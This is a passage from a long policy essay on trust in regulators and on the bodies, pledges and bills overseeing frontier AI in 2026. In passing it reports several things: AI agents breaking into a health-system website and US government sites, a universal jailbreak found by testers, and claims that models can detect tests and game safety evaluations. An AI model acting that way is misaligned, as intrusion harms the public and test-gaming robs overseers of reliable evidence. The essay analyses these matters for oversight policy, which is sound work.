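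Respondents who learned of an improvement gave the regulator an average of 6.32 on an eleven-point trust scale, and the others gave it 5.18. Whether the regulator was national or European made no significant difference. Representatives of regulated companies trusted it somewhat less overall than other respondents, but improvement raised their trust just as much.

This is encouraging for a body that really improves, since even the people it polices may notice. But the committee appeared in every version, so the experiment can't show whether the regulator would have earned the same trust by announcing its own progress. The story also presented the committee's verdict as settled, whereas real regulators and their critics often dispute such reviews.

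*Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance* (Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino, 2023) summarises surveys by TiGRE, a European research project on trust in regulation. Among 5,765 citizens in six countries, average trust in regulators of food safety, finance and data protection was above the midpoint of the scale. The project also surveyed insiders in nine countries, such as officials, legislators and regulated firms. Many of them trusted their national regulator while watching it closely, and those who did both tended to believe that the system performed well. However, those who watched very closely tended to be less accepting of how regulators reached decisions. These are associations between opinions, so they don't show that watchfulness improves regulation, but they do suggest that maximum trust is the wrong goal.

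TiGRE also tested how an agency should answer criticism, in an experiment where 1,568 Danes read about regulatory failures. In one story pesticide on broccoli poisoned people, in another hackers leaked data from an unsecured hospital server, and in a third a faulty bank system overcharged customers. Participants then read that the agency had stayed silent, made an excuse, justified its past actions, apologised or promised to act. A control group read nothing about its response.

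Maggetti and colleagues reported that silence produced the lowest trust in all three fields, and they advised agencies not to stay silent. In the food case, trust averaged 3.56 out of 7 after silence and 4.08 after a justification. In the data case, it averaged 3.21 after silence and 3.83 after a promise of action.

*Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025), the later journal article, draws more cautious conclusions. A justification worked significantly better than silence in the food and finance cases, and a promise of action did so in the data and finance cases. When the story blamed the finance regulator for being too strict, no response made a significant difference.

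Even where words helped, their effect was also limited. In the food case, trust was only slightly higher with the best answer than in the control group (3.92), whose story didn't mention the agency's response. The experiment measured trust right after people read the story, before anyone could know whether the agency would keep its promise.

### Why trust may lag behind conduct

Most people know little about what regulators do. *Citizen perceptions of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles* (Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and van Erp, 2023) reports on twelve focus groups with 60 people recruited through universities in six countries. Participants associated trustworthy regulators with transparency, integrity and expertise, but had limited knowledge of what their own food regulator did. Such people won't notice if a regulator quietly starts doing better work. The news covers poisonings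 and plane crashes at once, but usually not the disasters that inspectors prevented.

DCU Business School's *Five Key Steps for Restoring Trust in the Public Sector* says that a breach of integrity is much harder to repair than incompetence, because people tend to see incompetence as temporary and dishonesty as part of an organisation's character. A regulator that hid evidence may therefore need to make many honest decisions before the public stops seeing it as dishonest, and one new scandal can confirm that view.

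Openness can also lower trust for a time. *Public Trust in Elections* (Kerr and Lührmann, 2016) combined surveys of 59,904 people about 47 elections with expert ratings of election commissions and the media. People trusted the count more where the commission was independent in practice, but less where the media routinely criticised the government. Critical media tell voters about problems that a censored press would hide. A reformed body that publishes its errors may therefore look worse to the public than a secretive body that makes more errors.

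An election commission can improve its conduct and still have little public trust, as happened in Nigeria. After the badly run 2007 election, the government replaced the commission's head with Attahiru Jega, who was known nationally for his independence. Kerr and Lührmann credit the reforms with restoring the legitimacy of elections. Yet in their data, Nigerians asked about the 2011 election had the least faith in the vote count of any public in the study. The survey can't show whether trust had been even lower before.

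A body's reputation can also be better than its conduct, as when Kenya's interim commission was well regarded despite the bribery there. In the first years after a reform, a body's decisions against powerful parties are usually better evidence of recovery than its poll ratings. Low trust still matters for an election commission, because an accurate count is not much use if the losers reject it.

### Politics as a rival explanation

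Design may have little to do with recovery. Politicians who fear losing power may want an impartial oversight body, and officials may behave well while the public is watching. On this view, a strong statute or a broad appointment rule is a result of favourable politics and does little by itself.

There is good evidence that politics shapes design. Gilardi (2005) compared 106 regulators in 17 European countries and found that they had more legal independence where governments with different preferences often replaced one another. *Competing for transparency* found that Mexican states with closer political competition passed freedom-of-information laws sooner. The best explanation was that parties unsure of staying in office wanted these laws as insurance, so that they could get information from the government after losing.

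Aparicio and Ley present a simple model of electoral reform as a bargain. After an election, the opposition can accept the result or denounce it. If it denounces the result, the government can refuse reform or grant it, and it grants reform when it expects this to harm it less than further protests would. A weak opposition with a credible threat of protest can therefore win a fairer election body, while a party already doing well under the existing rules has less reason to demand one. Their evidence from the Mexican states partly fits the model, since pressure for reform settled down as the number of serious parties grew.

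Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Political Competition and Judicial Integrity* found that competition alone poorly predicted whether Mexican states adopted reforms to protect their courts from political influence.

Some gains faded with public attention but others lasted, which suggests that attention alone didn't drive recovery. American bank rules loosened after the 2008 crisis receded, and supervisors were slow to act on what they knew about Silicon Valley Bank. But Japan's nuclear regulator refused to let the Tsuruga-2 reactor restart 13 years after Fukushima, even though public support for restarts was growing, because the law put the burden of proof on the company and the company couldn't meet it.

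Another test is to compare bodies under the same government. In 2025 and 2026, one American administration nearly halted the consumer bureau through a new acting director and merged the offshore bureaus by order, while the FDA's legal powers stayed in place. How each attack worked depended heavily on the body's design. But the administration was not equally hostile to all three, so design can't fully explain the difference.

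Mexico is the reverse case, because the rule for choosing election councillors stayed the same while politics changed. Once one bloc held two-thirds of the seats, it could meet the two-thirds requirement without bargaining with its rivals.

Politics therefore seems to decide whether a serious reform happens and whether it can survive a determined majority. Design matters more in the years between, when it affects what officials can do and how many obstacles an opponent faces. One signature was enough to merge the American offshore bureaus, while Mexico's governing party has tried since 2022 to pass a lasting law that would shrink the election institute, without success so far.

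## The bodies that oversee frontier AI today and how they could fail

Oversight of frontier AI is about three years old. Britain and the United States announced the first government testing institutes in November 2023. No AI oversight body has yet failed and been reformed, as drug and aviation regulators have, but each body's powers and the people it depends on suggest how it might fail. The table covers the main public bodies and METR, a private American non-profit that tests models and reviews companies' safety claims. The budget and staff figures date from 2024 or 2025, so they may be too low.

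| Body | Legal basis | Money and staff | Access to models | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | none of its own; part of the government | about £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | companies' goodwill | none |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | none of its own; part of the Commerce Department | about $10 million from Congress in 2024 | voluntary agreements | none of its own |
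| EU AI Office | the EU's AI Act | European Commission budget; over 125 staff | can demand documents and test models | can order changes or withdrawal, and fine |
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | state law of 2025 | state budget | none; receives reports | fines, through the courts |
| New York's new office in its financial regulator | state law of 2025, in force from January 2027 | not yet clear | none; will receive reports | fines, through the courts |
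| METR | private non-profit | mainly donations | agreements with companies | can only publish |

### Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before companies release them. For example, OpenAI gave it GPT-5.5 before launch. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, and published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than companies do. But it can't compel a company to share a model without new legislation.

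In September 2026 the institute lost some of its access because of a US government decision. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration dropped the request after 17 days (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

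The institute is therefore most likely to fail by not preventing a disaster. It might never see the dangerous model, or it might find the danger but be unable to stop the release. Because it depends on goodwill, it also has a reason to keep its criticism mild, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision had a reason to go easy on lenders that could switch regulators. There is no sign that this has happened, and the institute's publication of the jailbreak is some evidence against it.

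The institute has no legal powers, so it depends heavily on its expertise. Jade Leung, who helped build it, gave up her full-time job as its chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became its vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

### Testing and export controls in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models by agreement with companies. In June 2026 President Trump added a second arrangement with an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have done so, because it invoked no existing statute and Congress had passed no new one.

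The government found another way to block a model on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what technology American companies may supply to foreigners, against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a stronger model called Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models. On 26 June Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. Hours earlier, OpenAI had restricted a new model at the administration's request (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that both Anthropic models were restored on 1 July. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is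 now deciding who gets access*, reported that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers.

The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions a suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. That is a guess about motives, and the government may have had a real security concern.

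Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they can't compare the government's decisions with its rules. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

This system is highly vulnerable to capture by the government of the day. An administration could block a model from a company it dislikes or approve a dangerous one from a company it favours, and the public would see only the outcome. Legal protection against dismissal by the president is unlikely to help. According to Gadinis, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. If so, any new federal AI regulator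 would start without the protection that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost in 2020.

### The EU and the American states

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The office's parent body, the European Commission, has been able to fine them since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also demand access to a model for testing, so unlike the British institute, it does not rely on developers' goodwill.

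The AI Office's weakness is its position inside the European Commission, which funds European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the companies the office might fine. The office itself both promotes and polices AI, two jobs that Japan separated for nuclear power after Fukushima. Carrigan's work on the American offshore oil regulator suggests that combining such jobs does less harm than political pressure does. The main risk for the AI Office is that political leaders, including commissioners who want Europe to catch up in AI, will discourage it from using its powers.

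The American states have binding laws but little technical capacity. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state can demand a model to test. California registered outside inspectors in September, but Gadinis complains that they have no written standard to inspect against.

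The states therefore depend on companies to notice and disclose their own incidents. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published its own reporting rules with a list of incidents that omitted this one. OpenAI also failed to notice that its agents had got into websites of two US government bodies; Transluce, an independent research lab, found those intrusions. State officials could easily miss a disaster in the same way if the company responsible hasn't noticed it.

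The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic later circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026) doubted it was better than no bill.

### FINRA and the companies' own standards body

Some AI companies want an industry body to set the rules, and their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry pays for it and it sets and enforces rules for its members. But federal law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to join, so a broker can't escape a strict decision by leaving. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, also approves FINRA's rules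 and can overturn its penalties and inspect FINRA itself.

FINRA has still missed serious fraud. In 2009 a committee of its board found that FINRA and its predecessor had received credible warnings since 2003 about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth about $7 billion. Staff held back partly because they doubted that the certificates of deposit he sold were securities and therefore under FINRA's authority. Officials at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later reasoned similarly about London Capital & Finance.

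In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since that month to create one, according to Görgen. They provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

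The plan copies FINRA without the parts that make FINRA hard to ignore. No law would require developers to join, and no public regulator would approve the rules. The companies first sought a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

The obvious danger is capture by companies. The founders might write standards that require little beyond their current practice, or expensive ones that they can afford and a smaller rival can't. Stigler thought industries seek this second kind of regulation. The capture might still be only weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since a body that favours its founders could be better for the public than no standards at all.

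An industry body can also become more independent later if it needs something from a public authority. Gadinis gives the example of the international accounting standards body, which the profession founded in 1973 and ran as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the body's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the body cut its standard-setting board's ties to the industry, and the board's members became full-time and gave up their positions at accounting firms. No American agency has yet made a similar demand of the AI companies, but the official in charge of Trump's new AI task force may let them set up a self-regulatory organisation (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), and could attach conditions.

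### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of its own board to read the auditor's reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The commitment also says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

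Trump called the accord "morally binding". Görgen observes that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that breaks the accord. This makes the accord particularly vulnerable to public disbelief, because even if an auditor did excellent work and found nothing wrong, the public would have only the company's word for it.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Its first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate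 "delayed notification" of incidents, and that one of them is building a reporting system. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The reporting system could fix one of the pledge's gaps, because someone outside the companies would at least hear about incidents. But the task force has the same weakness as the testing framework, because the president chose its leaders and no statute backs it. Axios has described the administration's approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

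### What METR could see at Anthropic

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on the company's internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

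Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public report made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But the reviewers had only the report. They could not search the company's records for something its staff had overlooked or left out. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position at Hamaoka, where it saw the 20 simulated earthquakes that Chubu Electric had chosen and none of the others. (Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its evidence dishonestly.)

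Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The veto still matters, because the public might never learn of a harsh review that a company suppressed.

The terms then improved from 15 October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

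METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access helped.

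Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Cultural capture would begin with ties like these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded reviewers to bank supervisors, but the supervisors of RBS and Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of contact with those banks and still acted too late.

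METR's published criticism is evidence against Anthropic having already captured it. For now, the bigger problem is probably public disbelief, because readers can't check evidence that only METR and Anthropic can see.

Better access would not settle every dispute, because the science is immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game such tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure alone can't solve this, even with full access to a model's internals and training records, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Outsiders can check Kenya's election count using published results forms because a ballot stays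 the same whoever looks at it, but an AI model might behave differently when it is examined.

### Evidence of capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews show what well-informed people feared at the time, not whether companies changed any particular policy.

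The events of 2026 are more direct evidence of influence. Companies are designing their own regulator, and one of them drafted a federal bill. Shapiro's test presumes capture where the government consistently adopts what firms favour. The White House pledge looks suspicious under that test, because it commits the signatories to little that they had not already offered.

Carpenter and Moss's stricter test requires evidence that industry pressure moved policy away from the public interest, and that evidence is mixed. The three leading developers wanted federal oversight of their standards body and did not get it. The administration had opposed binding rules for its own reasons, and in June it used export controls against one of those developers. Weak American regulation therefore seems to result at least as much from the White House's preferences as from pressure by these three companies.

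### Public trust

Americans already had little confidence in AI oversight before most of these events. In Pew Research Center surveys published in April 2025, 62 percent of American adults and 53 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. A pledge that relies on companies to police themselves also starts with little public trust, since 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

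In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries, also published in 2025, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Most respondents probably knew little about how any of the three regulates AI, so the answers may mostly reflect general opinions of the three.

Both surveys asked about governments, not about the AI Security Institute, the AI Office or METR, which most people have probably never heard of. Pollsters could still measure trust in these bodies before their first major failure, which hardly anyone did for the older regulators.

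## Building the capacity to recover into AI oversight

Most of the older regulators gained their best powers only after a disaster. AI oversight bodies are new enough that legislators could give them some of those powers before they fail. The earlier cases at least partly support eight features: an investigator with legal access to evidence, a basis in statute, secure funding, broad appointment, expert staff, guaranteed access to models, published reasons and regular outside review.

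### The main American proposals

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would make the largest developers hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in committee in September. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then.

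Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require less. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would need a court's permission to block a model. Safety advocates objected strongly, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

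Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive published a stricter outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the industry's overall pace.

Two academic proposals differ more from each other. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a new federal commission that could investigate, make rules and fine companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) favours private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

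| Proposal | Who would check models | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | licensed private verifiers, hired by developers | the commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's draft | private evaluators that certify themselves | a federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Amodei's outline | public agencies or testers they license, plus embedded evaluators | the government, under a set procedure |
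| Sunstein's commission | the commission | the commission, by emergency order |
| Ball's private governance | competing private bodies | nobody under the scheme itself, which is voluntary |

Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) questions whether AI companies should design their own policing, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. That is a good reason to read the company's proposals closely, though they may still be good. Congress may soon be more receptive, because Democrats take control of both houses in January. But one academic quoted by Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass.

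### A statute that can keep up

A statute would protect an AI regulator from being merged by one official's order, as the offshore drilling bureaus were. The usual objection is that Congress is too slow for AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators write rules for new technologies before anyone understands the problem, that large companies shape those rules, and that procedure makes them hard to update. Dickinson would mostly rely on old, general law, such as the law against fraud and the right to sue over injuries.

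This is a stronger argument against detailed statutes than against statutes in general. Congress could fix a regulator's existence, funding and powers in law, and leave the tests to rules that the regulator can change. Anthropic's draft does the reverse: according to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would also override several state laws, so only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

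The FRONTIER Act is more flexible, but it has a similar flaw. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its summary says officials may raise this threshold but mentions no power to lower it. Ball points out that "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through problems in steps, were plainly at the frontier but fell outside thresholds written before they existed. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computation, the act could miss them. Ball would regulate the company and all its models instead, which seems safer.

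Regularly revising the rules would also help. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts post-2008 bank regulation to AI and proposes reviewing, at least once a year, the categories of incident that companies must report, with a faster route for emergencies. But rules need officials to write them, and a post on the forum LessWrong complains in its title that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

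### What can replace protection from dismissal

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being dismissed at will by the president. The ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, overturned a 1935 decision that courts had at first applied broadly to multi-member commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). When the Court removed the consumer bureau director's protection from dismissal in 2020, it relied on the bureau having a single head. Reformers could still hope that a commission would be safer, but the new ruling largely ended that hope.

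The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In a separate case, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, keep her job while she fights her dismissal, but only by five votes to four, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The ruling was also narrow, because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

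Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss AI commissioners only for good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, so it would help least when a president most wanted to break it. Other substitutes look stronger:

- A body that belongs to Congress. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may still set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Such a body could probably investigate, test and publish, but it probably couldn't block a model, because that would mean exercising the president's power.
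- Several enforcers. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive companies' reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The president can't dismiss them.
- Money that arrives automatically. The consumer bureau's acting head could starve it simply by not asking for funds.

These rulings apply only in the United States. Other countries can still give the head of an AI regulator a protected term, though formal protection has only weakly predicted actual independence.

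### An investigator ready before the accident

AI needs a permanent investigator like the one in American aviation, and needs it even more than nuclear power does. Without one, a company may have replaced the model, and perhaps lost some of the logs, by the time a legislature agrees on an inquiry.

Sunstein's commission could investigate accidents, but it would sometimes be investigating its own mistakes. The summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no accident investigator. Congress could create a small investigative team in the legislative branch. The team would need a legal right to a company's logs, staff and test records, including records of tests the company chose not to report. Companies would have to preserve these records as soon as they learned of a serious incident.

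Serious AI accidents may be rare, but the team could gain experience before one happens by examining near misses, such as the AI agents that broke into government websites in 2026.

### The credit-rating problem

Many of the proposals rely on private testers, whose independence depends heavily on who hires them. Critics worry about a parallel with credit ratings. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to grade them, and investors rely on the grade. Before 2008, the agencies gave their top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. An agency that graded harshly risked losing the issuer's next deal to a rival.

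Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the safeguard in Anthropic's draft, which would let developers pay evaluators only if the payment doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator couldn't earn a bonus for a pass, but a developer unhappy with the results could still hire a different evaluator the next year.

The small number of AI companies makes this worse. An evaluator with four clients paying equal fees would risk a quarter of its revenue by failing one client's model, a larger share than the Office of Thrift Supervision got from Washington Mutual. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

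Licensing reduces the problem, because an evaluator that passes everything could lose its licence. But under the FRONTIER Act the developer would still choose its verifier. Ball's plan has the same weakness, since developers could choose among private bodies that compete partly on cost. The plan includes safeguards against these bodies lowering their standards to win business, and competition could also produce better methods. Even so, the history of American bank charters suggests that letting companies pick their overseers is risky.

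The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes a sharper separation between three jobs: writing safety standards, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. Each would have its own structure and finances. Only neutral, non-industry money could pay for the standards, but companies could pay for the tools, which every evaluator would use. This would make it harder for a company to influence both what counts as passing and which models pass.

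A levy could solve most of the remaining problem. Every large developer would pay a legally set share of its revenue into a public fund, and a public body would use the money to hire evaluators and assign them to models. A developer that got a harsh evaluator couldn't replace it or cut its pay. If the covered companies had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million a year. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised the same amount for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

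Industry money would still carry some risk. To avoid the problem with the FDA's user fees, an AI levy should come without performance goals that the companies helped write.

### Commissioners and testing staff

Mexico's election institute worked best when rival parties had to agree on its members. Sunstein suggests five commissioners for AI, which would bring in more views than a single head. The FRONTIER Act would instead give most of the rule-making power to one official, chosen by the commerce secretary. Limiting each party to three of five seats would help, but after *Slaughter* a president could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Sharing appointments between parties therefore protects an American body less than it protected Mexico's institute.

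A board also needs protection from the companies it oversees. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that this safeguard can weaken through "composition drift", as public members acquire conflicts of interest. For instance, a public member might take on consulting work for an AI company mid-term. Members should therefore have to declare new interests throughout their terms, and somebody should check the declarations, which hardly anyone did in France.

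A regulator that relies on outside evaluators still needs its own experts, or it can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one. It doesn't need as many as the companies have, but its experts must hear about risky changes. The FAA's safety engineers did not hear about them in the case of MCAS.

The harder problem is that most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them, or may want to. A regulator that refused to hire them would have few experts, but hiring them without conditions would invite capture. As a compromise, Mehta would let company engineers rotate through government working groups but keep them away from reports by their own employer. This is a start, though similar rules for secondees in Japan left other conflicts of interest.

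A safer arrangement would keep temporary staff out of decisions to approve or block models. Permanent staff would sell any AI shares and wait perhaps a year, paid by the regulator, before joining a company they had overseen. This would cost money and deter some good applicants, but a lifetime ban might deter nearly all of them.

### Access, and what a test can establish

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies now grant testers access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a right to unredacted records at any time, and Amodei would require every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Either requirement would be much better than relying on companies' goodwill.

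Mehta offers a way to show how much access matters. Each hour of testing counts for more if the tester is independent and can see inside the model:

score = hours × independence × access

Mehta suggests access weights of 1.0 for full access to a model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain the model, 0.4 for heavy use through a company's programming interface, and 0.2 for ordinary use of that interface. Suppose independent outsiders, with an independence weight of 1, spend 1,000 hours on ordinary use. They score 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 200. If the company's own team spends the same time with full access, and we give it an independence weight of 0.3, it scores 1,000 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 300. On these numbers, outsiders with poor access add less oversight than insiders do, even after a heavy discount for the insiders' lack of independence.

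Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and the score measures effort rather than safety. A deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a frontier model is safe. Benchmarks become too easy, results come without error margins, and a model can change after its test.

Who bears the burden of proof matters more when there is no settled way to measure a model's safety. If the regulator must prove danger, any uncertainty helps the company, as it helped the maker of Vioxx. But a company required to prove safety may never succeed, and useful models could stay off the market for years. A sensible middle course would be for the regulator to grant limited approvals that expire. A company could release a model for some uses, collect evidence, and then apply to add more uses. The regulator would have to state how uncertain it was, and it could correct a mistake at the next renewal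 without first admitting to a scandal.

### Public reasons and secret annexes

Kenya could publish its polling-station results because they revealed nothing sensitive, but the results of an AI test may include instructions for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations says that a body with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for spies.

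Sunstein suggests that an AI commission could write its first report on risks in a classified and a public version. A regulator could do the same for every major decision. The public part would state what the regulator decided, what kinds of tests it relied on, who ran them, how uncertain the results were and whether any staff disagreed. A classified annex would hold the dangerous details. The regulator could also send each annex to a congressional committee on the day of the decision, so that nobody could quietly rewrite it after an accident.

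The regulator should decide what stays secret, after hearing from the company. The FRONTIER Act permits redactions to protect trade secrets and for other reasons, which could cover a great deal. Even with good rules, most people would have to trust somebody else's reading of the annex. Choosing readers from rival parties, as Mexico once did with its election councillors, would make that reading somewhat easier to trust.

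An outside reviewer could also read the annexes. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's auditor would report every year on the verifiers and their independence from industry. That is one of the bill's best features, but the reviewer should examine the regulator too. The reviewer should also pick a few real decisions and retrace them from the original evidence, rather than only check that the right procedures exist, which is the suspected weakness of Australia's reviews.

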